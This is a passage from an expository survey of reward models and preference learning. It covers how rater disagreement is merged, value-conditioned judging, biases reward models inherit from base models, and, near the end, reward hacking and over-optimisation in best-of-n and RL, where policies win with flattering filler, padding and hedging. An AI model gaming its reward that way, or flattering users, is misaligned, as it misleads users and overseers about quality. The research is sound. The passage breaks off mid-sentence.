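Ali and colleagues also tested how much these choices affect a trained policy. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five responses to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. The responses came from a language model without safety training, and some were vile. On average, three people rated each response, and their ratings on the five-point scale differed in 85% of cases.

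The researchers then fine-tuned seven open models with DPO on differently merged versions of the toxicity ratings. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the resulting policies' outputs from 0 to 1. Compared with no fine-tuning, toxicity changed as follows:

| How the ratings were merged | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All ratings kept | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
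| One rater chosen per response | −0.146 |
| Only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping all ratings reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal. But keeping all ratings also provides about three labels per response, while majority voting leaves one, and the paper describes no adjustment for this. Averaging also leaves one label per response and does nearly as well as keeping all ratings, which suggests that the number of labels isn't the whole explanation. This result also weakens the case that disagreement itself is useful, because an average doesn't record who disagreed or how strongly. An average of 3 could come from three people who all chose 3 or from three who chose 1, 3 and 5. The experiment is better evidence for using every rating than for preserving the division between raters.

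Finer scales helped too. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with the five-point scale, 0.225 with three points and 0.198 with a binary one, so the five-point scale was 22% more effective than the binary one. But all participants answered on the five-point scale, and the researchers converted their answers afterwards, dropping the neutral ones for the binary version. The test therefore shows the effect of discarding detail that people have already given, not how they would have answered a binary question.

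The raters' gender, politics and race made a smaller difference. Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's. Conservatives' odds of giving a higher emotional awareness rating were 27% above liberals', and Black participants' were 44% above White participants'. Policies trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. On emotional awareness, policies trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and policies trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'.

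GPT-4o-mini judged all the policies by a single standard, so a policy that had learned Black participants' idea of emotional awareness would lose points wherever that idea differs from GPT-4o-mini's. These differences therefore don't show whose feedback is best. The study also trained no reward models. Its results suggest that the merging rule and the choice of raters would affect a reward model too, since DPO learns from the same kind of data. But people agree that less toxicity is better, and there is no similar agreement on how much weight to give a father's independence.

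### Scoring by the user's stated values

A reward model can take a description of the user's values, rather than a criterion, as its context. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models use such descriptions. The values come from respondents to the World Values Survey, which places people on two axes, one from traditional to secular and the other from survival (a priority on economic and physical security) to self-expression. The test crosses 18 respondents who have different combinations of values with 16 combinations of style preferences (long or short, hard or easy to read, confident or tentative, warm or cold), which gives 288 user profiles.

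GPT-4o wrote two responses to each of 24 questions, leaning towards opposite sides of a survey statement, and then rewrote them in each style. There are six pairs for each combination of profile, question and style dimension. In four of them, the responses take different sides, and the correct choice is the one that fits the user's values. The responses share a style in two of these four pairs and differ in style in the other two. In the remaining two pairs, both responses take the same side, and the correct choice is the one in the user's preferred style. There are 165,888 comparisons in total.

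The experiment covered four language models used as judges and two trained Skywork reward models. Without information about the user, accuracy should be about 50%. Adding either the user's values or the user's style preferences raised accuracy by about 12 points on average. Adding both helped more, especially when the prompt stated which should take priority. The best model's accuracy rose from 42% without context to about 75% with the full profile. Value information helped the language-model judges most, while the trained reward models made better use of style. The Llama-based Skywork model averaged only about 54% across all settings for most types of user.

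When models received only the relevant statements about the user, accuracy was above 99%, leaving a gap of over 25 points. Accuracy was this high partly by design, because Ghate and colleagues kept only questions that GPT-4.1 answered correctly when given the relevant information. The result shows that the pairs have a recoverable answer, but not that an ordinary reward model could reach 99%. The gap mainly reflects how hard it is to find the right statement in a full profile of about 200. To compare answers to "Should I believe in God?", a model has to pick out "God is not important in my life" from among statements about newspapers, strikes and neighbourhood crime. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised GPT-4.1-Mini's accuracy by 5 to 6 points when it had value information, but did not help two of the other three.

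The six models also favoured style over values, by 33 points on average, when one response fitted the user's values, the other fitted her preferred style, and the prompt didn't say which mattered more. The researchers suspected that 200 value statements might be harder to use than four style statements, so they repeated the test with four of each, and the models still favoured style. If the daughter has asked for short answers and cares deeply about her father's independence, such a model may well favour a short response that tells her to take the keys.

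When given no profile, all six models tended to prefer responses that treat God as unimportant, express low national pride, place less weight on respect for authority, and put quality of life ahead of economic and physical security. They differed on abortion, homosexuality and trust in other people. Overall, their choices placed them in the secular, self-expression quarter of the survey's map, which holds 29% of the roughly 94,000 respondents. The opposite quarter is the largest, with 41%.

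Some of this secular leaning may be a preference for balance. In the printed example about God, the response for secular users describes both believers and people who find meaning elsewhere, while the response for religious users presents only the benefits of faith. A model that rewards even-handed answers would score the first higher even if it had no bias against religion. Ghate and colleagues acknowledge that on some topics the two responses are not true opposites.

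Training on only one side of a value conflict can make a model worse at following the other. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences*, fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter policy on answers from one side, such as those that favour taking risks over avoiding them. The policy then picked the fitting option 85% of the time for users on that side but 35% of the time for users on the other. Training on both sides of each conflict together raised these figures to 88% and 82%. The same approach might help a reward model that takes values as input, but the study trained only policies.

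### From many scores to one response

A spread, a set of group scores or a user profile still has to lead to one response. Suppose a third response to the daughter sets out the case for taking the keys now and the case for talking first, and leaves the decision to her. Both groups value it at 0.65. With the other values unchanged, the choice depends on the rule:

| Rule | Response |
|---|---|
| Highest average | Autonomy-first (0.70) |
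| Best result for the worse-off group | Both cases (0.65 for each group) |
| Follow the user | Safety-first for the larger group, autonomy-first for the smaller |

No amount of preference data can determine which row of this table to choose. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own method, which they describe as utilitarian, and they say it leaves open how to combine conflicting preferences fairly.

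A model that predicts a spread of scores also needs a rule for choosing between responses. Fang and colleagues tried scoring each response by a low point in its distribution instead of its mean. Suppose the safety-first response has a mean of 1.0 and a spread of 1.0, and the autonomy-first response has a mean of 0.6 and a spread of 0.3. The safety-first response has the higher mean, but at the tenth percentile, which is the mean minus 1.28 spreads, it scores −0.28 and the less divisive autonomy-first response scores 0.22. In their experiments, picking the best of several responses by a lower percentile led to higher scores from a separate, larger reward model. That is a good reason for caution about uncertain scores, but it can't show that the rule is fairer, because the larger model also gives just one score per response. The rule also can't give priority to a particular group, because a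 low percentile doesn't identify who dislikes a response, and the people who most dislike one response may be different from those who most dislike the other.

Presenting several views avoids choosing between the values, and it gives the daughter arguments she may not have considered. It works less well if her father plans to drive tonight and she needs to know what to do. Someone also has to decide which views to include. Wu and Bodhwani argue that these should be views that people actually hold or have endorsed, since a model can generate many different answers and still leave out positions that matter. They distinguish this aim from matching the population's shares, under which a policy would give safety-first advice in 70% of conversations if 70% of people favoured it. Matching shares makes sense for simulating a survey, but when used for advice it makes what the daughter hears depend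 on chance. They found 38 cases of research pursuing one of these aims for a defined group of people, and only four concerned presenting a range of views.

### Following the user on moral questions

The best argument for following the user is that an assistant that doesn't will still favour some view. A religious user who asks about faith will tend to get whatever view the developers' data favoured, which in EVALUESTEER was the secular one. The user also knows her own circumstances and has to live with her decision. If she has thought about what she owes her father, an assistant that keeps steering her towards the average annotator's view shows little respect for her judgement. Padmakumar and colleagues suggest that adapting models to individuals or communities may be more promising than building one model to represent everyone.

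This argument is strong for choices that mainly affect the user, such as how to observe a religious holiday or whether to give up a secure job for a more meaningful one. It is much weaker when other people bear the consequences, as the father and other road users do here. Following the daughter would give her authority over people who have no part in the conversation.

Acting on a user's values also requires knowing them. A model that reaches 75% accuracy with a profile of 200 explicit statements still picks the wrong response in one comparison in four. Inferring values from nationality or age would be less accurate, because people within a group disagree so much. Even an accurate profile may not show which response the user wants. Someone who says that independence is important may be asking about the car keys because she doubts that it should decide this case. She may want an argument against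 her first instinct, and a reward model trained to favour responses that match her profile would give that argument a lower score.

Survey profiles also mix values with beliefs about facts. The printed EVALUESTEER profile, for example, includes the statement that immigration increases the crime rate. A reward model that adapts to the whole profile could learn to prefer answers that confirm such beliefs, whether or not they are true, and this could easily lead to flattery. Ghate and colleagues warn that the same techniques could push users towards ideological positions, and that using real profiles would require consent and a way for users to inspect and delete them.

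Wu and Bodhwani also object that serving each person according to her own values doesn't show anybody the disagreement, even if the model infers every user's values perfectly. A daughter would hear the case for whichever she puts first, safety or independence, and wouldn't learn from the assistant that many thoughtful people would decide differently. A developer could limit this by letting the user's values set the style and emphasis of the advice while requiring every response to mention the father's interests and the risk to others. But that requirement is also a value judgement, and the developer would have to make it because the user's profile can't supply it.

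## What trained reward models reward

Developers usually judge a finished reward model by its pairwise accuracy on held-out labels, but accuracy is a poor measure of the model's values. Suppose a test set has 1,000 pairs. In 980, the better response is a matter of fact, skill or obvious harm. The other 20 resemble the car keys pair, with ten labels for safety and ten for autonomy. One reward model always scores the safety-first response higher, and another always prefers the autonomy-first response. If both get the same 882 of the 980 ordinary pairs right, each has an accuracy of 89.2%. Yet a policy trained on the first would tell the daughter to take the keys, and one trained on the second would tell her to talk to her father. Even if all 20 contested labels favoured safety, their accuracies would differ by only two percentage points.

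Such differences can arise by chance. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained the same language model five times, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference labels. The resulting 25 reward models for each task and model size had nearly identical accuracy. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, the largest models averaged 69.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time. Some of those disagreements must be harmless, since several of the 16 may be about equally good. The rest are harder to dismiss, because reward models from other pretraining runs scored the picked response clearly lower than models from the same run did. The labels therefore did not fully determine what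 each model rewarded, and the pretraining run also affected it.

Stricter tests catch some of this. *RMGAP* (2026) measures how often a model scores the preferred response above all three rejected ones, and checks whether its ranking survives paraphrasing. A model that gets each comparison right 90% of the time would get all three right only 73% of the time, if the comparisons were independent. These tests expose fragile models, but like plain accuracy, they depend on who labelled the pairs. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) instead looks for the pairs on which reward models disagree most. This suits contested values better because finding disagreements doesn't require knowing the right answer.

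*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) had seven open reward models score every answer option in opinion surveys, converted the scores to percentages, and compared these with people's answers. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the models' match with PRISM participants ranged from 0.732 to 0.930, although all seven had done well on RewardBench. The models were more alike in which groups they matched best. On a set of US opinion surveys, they came closest to Southerners and people with less formal education, whereas the newer models in EVALUESTEER leaned secular. However, a reward model that scores all options almost equally produces nearly even percentages, which resemble the answers of any divided population. A high match may therefore reflect flat scores rather than shared opinions.

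### Regressing scores on features

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much individual features of a response add to its score. It used the 160,800 pairs of HH-RLHF and two small reward models from the open-source project OpenAssistant. The first model was trained on three other datasets, covering web-based question answering, summarisation and synthetic instructions. The second was trained on those three and HH-RLHF, so comparing the two models shows what training on HH-RLHF changed.

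GPT-4 Turbo labelled each text as having or lacking 19 features. Two of them, helpfulness and harmlessness, were what the dataset was meant to teach. The researchers called the other 17 "spoiler" features, and these included eloquence and positive sentiment. They then fitted a linear regression:

$$r(t) = \alpha_i + \sum_{\tau} \beta_\tau\, t(\tau) + \varepsilon$$

Here $t$ is a prompt with one of its responses, $t(\tau)$ is 1 if the text has feature $\tau$ and 0 otherwise, and $\varepsilon$ is the part of the score that the features don't explain. The constant $\alpha_i$ is the same for both responses in pair $i$, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The weight $\beta_\tau$ is how many points feature $\tau$ adds to the score when the other listed features stay the same.

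Training on HH-RLHF raised the reward model's weight on harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09. For two responses that differ only in harmlessness, the Bradley-Terry formula converts these weights to a 30% chance of preferring the harmless one before training and an 89% chance after. The weight on eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Both changes were in the intended direction, though the model still rewarded eloquence.

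A regression can only estimate weights for the features researchers list, and those weights can include the effects of unlisted features. GPT-4 Turbo would probably call both car-key responses harmless, in which case the weight of 2.09 would not help predict which one scores higher. To learn how a reward model weighs the father's independence, researchers would have to add that feature and find enough pairs in which it varies separately from the others.

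### When the model contradicts its own training labels

After training, the second model still gave the rejected response the higher score in 26% of the HH-RLHF pairs. These were not new pairs, since the model had trained on this dataset. Revel and colleagues compared the scores before and after training, and also derived a preference from GPT-4 Turbo's labels for helpfulness and harmlessness:

| Reward model's match with the human label | Share of pairs | AI labeller agreed with the human label |
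|---|---|---|
| Matched before and after | 48% | 86% |
| Matched only after | 26% | 74% |
| Matched only before | 8% | 47% |
| Matched neither time | 18% | 34% |

In the last row, the AI labeller, GPT-4 Turbo, agreed with the human annotator only about a third of the time. It was trained separately from the reward model, so when both contradict a label, the label may well be wrong. This is plausible for HH-RLHF because its crowdworkers often disagreed with Anthropic's researchers. The reward model may therefore be right in some of the 26% of cases where it disagreed with the human label, and training it to match every label could make it worse.

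There are possible explanations other than faulty labels. Both models learned from large amounts of text and may share its biases, a possibility Revel and colleagues raise. The AI labeller also applied a single rule to all pairs, although the HH-RLHF labels answer two different questions. An annotator who correctly picked the more helpful response could be counted as wrong because that response was also more harmful. It is unclear how often this happened, because the paper says its rule puts helpfulness first but then describes preferring a less helpful, less harmful response.

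The labeller also found no difference between the responses in 73% of pairs, so its agreement rates can only cover the other 27%. Most labels in the dataset therefore have no second judgement to compare them with. Revel and colleagues checked some pairs by hand and often couldn't tell the two responses apart either.

They also had a small language model reword a random 1% of the pairs without changing the meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human labels fell from 74% to 71%. Of the features they tracked, only a change in how positive the text sounded had a statistically significant effect, and it raised the odds of a new mismatch by just 12 or 13%.

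### Scoring every one-word answer

Feature lists and survey options limit what researchers can find. To avoid choosing the answers in advance, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as a response to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Tokens are the units in which a language model processes text, including whole words, word fragments, emoji and bits of code. Llama 3 has about 128,000 of them and Gemma 2 about 256,000. Sorting the scores ranks every possible one-token answer from best to worst.

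The researchers did this for ten open reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, nine of them from the top 20 on RewardBench. The rankings were positively correlated but far from identical, even for two models from the same developer. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to forms of "love", followed by words such as "wonder" and "hope". The one built on Llama scored "freedom" highest and also ranked "opportunity" and "discovery" highly. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama-based one gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of code.

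Models that were close together on the RewardBench leaderboard ranked tokens more similarly, and leaderboard position predicted this similarity better than developer, size or base model did. This is only weak evidence that accuracy is a guide to values, because ten models are too few to separate leaderboard position from the other factors. The three highest-placed models were all 27-billion-parameter Gemma models, and the next three were all 8-billion-parameter Llama models. The base model also explained a little of the similarity that leaderboard position did not.

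Changing "best" to "worst" in the question did not simply reverse the ranking. Many tokens, such as code fragments, sensibly scored badly as answers to both questions. A few, including "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both. For "best", scores separated positive words from one another more sharply than negative words in nine of the ten models. For "worst", they separated negative words more sharply, but only five models showed this clearly. Christian and colleagues suggest that asking annotators which response is better, and never which is worse, may leave reward models less precise about harmful text. They did not test this, and Anthropic's harmlessness annotators were asked to pick the more harmful response.

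Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. After the researchers controlled for how positive each word was, this held in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". Annotators have no obvious reason to prefer a common word as an answer, so the pattern may be left over from pretraining, when a model learns to predict likely text.

### Terms for social groups

Several models gave very low scores to terms for social groups, such as "homosexuals". The researchers compared the models with people using data from a website where 12,515 users had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts from Wikipedia. Out of more than 7,000 items, "Black people" ranked about 203rd among the users and 6,591st on average among the models. Some difference is to be expected, because the users don't represent any population and also saw pictures, but that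 seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

The low scores more likely reflect a learned penalty for mentioning these groups than a low value placed on them. In a search for longer answers with one of the models, "Jews" appeared in the lowest-scoring answers to both the "greatest" and the "worst" question. If the score measured how highly the model rated a group, a term at the bottom of one list should be near the top of the other. Christian and colleagues suggest that the model learns the penalty because harmlessness data often mention these groups in hateful or unsafe text, which annotators reject, but they did not check this against the training data. A policy trained on such scores might avoid naming the groups at all, even when a user needs information about them.

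These rankings can also be noisy. Their average rank correlation with the human ranking was 0.29, and although five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, another ranked "Sports bra" first. Reward models train on full replies, so their scores for one-word answers may be a poor guide to how they would score several paragraphs of advice. The search for longer answers produced similar patterns, but it covered few prompts, and many of the answers it found were ungrammatical.

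### Agency and communion

The contrast between "love" and "freedom" led to a second study, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether the contrast came from the pretrained models that the reward models were built on. The study used psychologists' word lists for two broad dimensions, agency and communion. Agency covers individual goals (such as "success" and "ability"), and communion covers relationships (such as "family" and "friendship"). Ten leading reward models scored these words as answers to 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

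Reward models based on Llama ranked agency words higher, and communion words lower, than those based on Gemma did. The pattern reversed for the "worst thing" questions, as expected if the scores reflect values and not just familiarity with certain words. The differences were medium-sized (Cohen's $d$ between 0.40 and 0.43).

The Llama-based models favored agency words only relative to the Gemma-based models. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, the Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

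A second word list, based on five moral foundations, gave less clear results. Llama-based models ranked words for authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, and words for care, loyalty and sanctity lower. But for authority, loyalty and sanctity, the differences went the same way whether the question was about the best thing or the worst. If the rankings reflected only values, models that ranked authority higher as the best thing should have ranked it lower as "the worst thing ever". For these three foundations, the scores may partly reflect which words a model tends to score highly as an answer to any question.

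### Tracing the difference to the base models

To test whether the reward models inherited this difference from the language models they were built on, Christian and colleagues looked at the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers. They found the same pattern, including the reversal for negative questions, in both the original pretrained models and the versions later tuned to follow instructions.

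They then compared the two models across their whole shared vocabulary. By the same mathematics as in DPO, any two language models define a reward that would turn the first into the second:

$$r_{1\to2}(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_2(y\mid x)}{\pi_1(y\mid x)} + c(x)$$

In practice, this formula gives too much importance to tokens that neither model would ever produce. Suppose Gemma gives "Freedom" a probability of 0.1 and Llama gives it 0.4. The log ratio is 1.39. A stray code fragment with probabilities of $10^{-12}$ and $10^{-9}$ has a log ratio of 6.9, although no user would ever see it. The researchers therefore multiplied the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

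$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities under the first and second model. "Freedom" now gets 0.35 and the code fragment practically zero. To check the measure, they fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words related to authority, such as "duty" and "obedience". Comparing the copy with the original recovered all ten.

When they applied this to the step from Gemma to Llama, "Freedom" ranked first of 85,517 tokens and "Love" ranked second to last, ahead of only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models of various sizes, and the gap mostly grew with size. The 21 results aren't independent, because they reuse ten models from two families, but they show that the difference isn't limited to two small models.

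### Training on identical data

The strongest evidence comes from a controlled experiment. Because the public reward models differed in their data and training methods as well as their base models, Christian and colleagues trained their own from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, using the same preference pairs, settings and Bradley-Terry loss for both. They did this with a Skywork dataset of about 77,000 pairs and with samples of between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from a larger collection called Unified Feedback.

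The two reward models' scores moved closer together during training on the Skywork pairs. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice", and the Llama-based model raised its scores for communion words such as "families". The gap between the models was widest at the start and narrowed over the first four checkpoints, saved 1,000 steps apart. It stopped narrowing after about a third of the training and remained at the end.

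Training on more pairs narrowed the gap, but the source of the pairs made little difference. It took roughly 100,000 pairs to close most of the gap, though two other results suggest that this number is not enough in general. In an exploratory test, the researchers added a reward model based on Qwen2.5 3B, which favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one. The gap between it and the Llama-based model did not shrink during training on the Skywork pairs and may have grown. It was still there with 106,000 pairs. There was also a large gap between two public reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. Their training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, and may also preserve its preferences.

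The scoring layer starts with random weights, but its input comes from the base model, which may explain how a value can survive training. If the base model represents "freedom" as closely related to good things, a layer that learns to reward good things will reward "freedom" too, unless the pairs teach it otherwise. This account is plausible but not established, and Christian and colleagues leave the mechanism to future work.

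The experiment's reward models had only 2 or 3 billion parameters, and the researchers trained small added matrices instead of all the weights, which may have restricted how much training could change the models. They tracked the gap using one-word answers to a single question. Three families of base models are too few to show how much base models vary in general.

It is also unclear how these reward models would score the car keys pair. A Llama-based model might score the autonomy-first response higher because the father's independence sounds like agency, but that response also recommends a conversation between father and daughter, which sounds like communion. Finding out would require scoring the two full responses.

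### Moral judgements without human labels

Base models also contain moral judgements specific enough to use as labels. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei extracted them in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) using Internal Coherence Maximization, an algorithm from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025). The algorithm labels statements true or false without human answers. It scores a set of labels by how well the base model can predict each one from all the others, and subtracts points for contradictions, such as "A is better than B" alongside "B is better than A". It starts with a few random labels, then repeatedly adds or changes a label, repairs any contradictions, and keeps the change if the score improves. It occasionally keeps a change that lowers the score, to avoid getting stuck.

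The researchers tested four base models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. For every model, the labels matched the human ones at least 81% of the time on 2,024 everyday judgements from a collection called Norm Bank, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. This was about as good as fine-tuning on human labels. The smallest Llama model did barely better than chance when simply asked, so most of its ability was hard to elicit by prompting.

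Results varied more on ETHICS, a benchmark divided by moral framework. On commonsense morality, Mistral 7B's score rose from 67% to 96%. On the utilitarian questions, where the model must pick the more pleasant of two situations, its score rose from 49% to 60%, and even the 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached only 82%.

Alizadeh and colleagues also trained a reward model this way. They labelled 4,000 examples with the algorithm, trained a first reward model on them, used it to label the rest of about 199,000 examples, and trained a final one on the full set. The final model was right on 71 to 75% of held-out moral judgements, close to the accuracy of a reward model trained on human labels. A policy trained with it won 71.7% of comparisons against one trained with the human-labelled reward model, though the paper's main text doesn't identify who or what judged them.

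These results are good evidence that base models have learned widely shared moral judgements, but much weaker evidence that they have learned contested ones, because ETHICS excludes ambiguous items and keeps those on which most annotators agreed. Nearly everyone thinks it wrong to feed a neighbour's dog expired meat, whereas annotators would probably have disagreed too much about the car keys question for it to be included.

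Searching for coherent labels can also produce labels for the wrong concept. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of label-free methods, including one related to Internal Coherence Maximization that takes less compute. One dataset contained political statements that differed in both accuracy and political leaning. Even when prompted to judge whether a statement was accurate, almost every method produced labels that tracked political leaning more closely than accuracy. The methods apparently followed the difference most salient to the model, regardless of the question.

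In another test, Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to maths problems with liberal and conservative claims about what ought to be done. A good method would give extreme scores to right and wrong solutions and middling scores to the political claims, so nearly all of the variation in scores would come from the maths. For every label-free method, the maths accounted for less than 60% of the variation, where 50% would mean about equal confidence on both. A developer who used such a method to label the car keys pair might get a confident label that reflected only which value was more prominent in the base model.

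### What is left for preference pairs to do

If a base model already distinguishes kind from cruel and honest from dishonest, preference pairs only have to determine which concepts count towards the score, and how much each counts when two conflict. Pairs in which one response is plainly better in every way can determine which concepts count, but not their relative weights. A reward model can fit all of these pairs and still get its weighting of independence against safety from its base model, or from random variation in pretraining.

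The contested pairs are the ones that could settle the weighting, but many filters for gap size and consistency remove them. The 100,000 pairs that Christian and colleagues used were general preference data, in which few annotators were probably choosing between agency and communion. Far fewer contrastive pairs aimed at that choice might have closed the gap, but Christian and colleagues didn't try this.

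Developers can check whether their pairs have settled a value by training reward models from two or three base models on the same data, then comparing their scores on the car keys pair and others like it. If one reward model gives the higher score to taking the keys and another gives it to talking first, the data haven't settled the question, and the result depends on the choice of base model. Agreement is weaker evidence that the data have settled it, because the base models may have started with the same preference.

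## Reward hacking and attempts to repair it

Developers measure a reward model's accuracy on responses like those in its training pairs. Policy training then moves the policy towards whatever scores highest, including styles and formats that were rare in those pairs. Zhao notes that the reward model has to extrapolate to score these responses. If it scores some of them too high, the policy will drift towards them. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy raises its score this way without getting better by the standard that the score should track.

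### How selection finds errors

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose the quality of the responses is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each score is the quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation 0.5. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that quality then makes up, on average, a fixed share of any extra score, equal to the variance of quality divided by the total variance. Here that share is 1/1.25, or 80%, so a response that scores 3 points above average is 2.4 points better on average. Under these assumptions, sampling more responses always improves the expected quality of the one kept, but by less than its expected score rises.

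A rare but large error changes this. Let one response in 1,000 be flattering filler with a true quality of −1 and a score of 8:

| Responses sampled ($n$) | Average score of the winner | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 6.4 | 0.4 |
| 10,000 | 8.0 | −1.0 |

The filler wins whenever it is among the samples, and a set of 1,000 samples includes it 63% of the time. But it would appear in only about one test pair in 500, so misjudging it every time would lower the reward model's accuracy by just 0.2 percentage points.

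Some errors in a reward model do no damage. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that scores every response too high by the same amount but still ranks them correctly. An error leads to hacking only if it places some responses above better ones and the policy can find the overrated responses.

### The over-optimisation curve

Gao and colleagues measured how true quality changes as optimisation continues. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as a "gold" standard and treated its scores as true quality. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs, held back 10% for testing, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised policies against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement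 learning, and tracked the gold score.

They plotted it against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. The gold score, counted from the starting policy's average, followed one curve for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

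The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and between proxies. Roughly, $a$ measures how fast quality rises at first, and $b$ measures how fast the proxy's errors reduce the gain. The slope of the best-of-n curve is $a - 2bd$, so quality peaks at $d = a/(2b)$, where the gain is $a^2/(4b)$. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, the gain peaks at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$, and falls back to zero at $d = 5$. Reaching the peak takes about 1,400 samples, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 6.25.

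Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger proxies and more training pairs led to higher gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 pairs barely beat chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but did not over-optimise more. The KL penalty worked like early stopping, in that it limited how far the policy moved but did not improve the gold score at a given distance. They warn that the KL penalty result may depend on their training settings.

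These curves show how far a policy departs from the preferences of another reward model, the gold model, rather than from people's preferences. The gold model also gave every pair a definite winner, so the experiment contains no disagreement about values.

### What later work has changed

DPO has the same problem even though it does not use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by win rates judged by GPT-4 and found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and related methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length did not stop the decline in win rates and may have made it worse.

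A rise followed by a fall is also only one possibility. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) derives four for best-of-n sampling: as $n$ grows, average quality can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. These are the only possibilities if quality changes direction at most once as the score rises, but the paper states its theorem for any bounded measure of quality, which is too general. Suppose quality is 1 for responses in the bottom half of the score distribution or between the 90th and 99.9th percentiles, and 0 for all others. Average quality is then 0.60 at $n = 1$, 0.39 at $n = 3$, 0.95 at $n = 50$ and 0.37 at $n = 1{,}000$, so it changes direction twice. The paper also provides an algorithm that finds the best $n$, but it needs true quality scores for a sample of responses.

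Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons, $M$, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean law. In their simplified model, the gain over the starting policy is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of quality, and $p$ is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The best of $m$ independent draws from a bell curve lies at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the mean on average. Since $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, about $2pM$ of them relevant, the labels can't identify anything better than the best of those. A KL limit of $K$ similarly allows a choice of roughly the best of $e^K$ responses. Letting the policy move much further than $\log(pM)$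 therefore adds risk without adding any possible gain.

Aouad and colleagues tested how peak quality depends on the number of comparisons, $M$, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$ and 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$. The exact form is uncertain, but returns clearly diminish. Going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 11%. The researchers selected or reweighted sampled responses instead of training a policy, and again used a model in place of people.

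### Why value-laden prompts are exposed

The gold scores made the decline visible in these experiments, and an answer key can do so in mathematics. For the car keys question, a developer has only the reward model's score, which keeps rising even if the answers get worse. Asking people to judge the answers is only a partial check, because a policy can exploit features that look like good judgement. People may mistake agreement with the daughter for respect, hedging for care, and a warm tone for compassion.

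He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, found six suspicious patterns that a public reward model seemed to favour: padding, polished language, repeating the user's own details, widening the scope, decisive wording, and precise-looking statements of uncertainty. An invented response to the daughter could combine all six:

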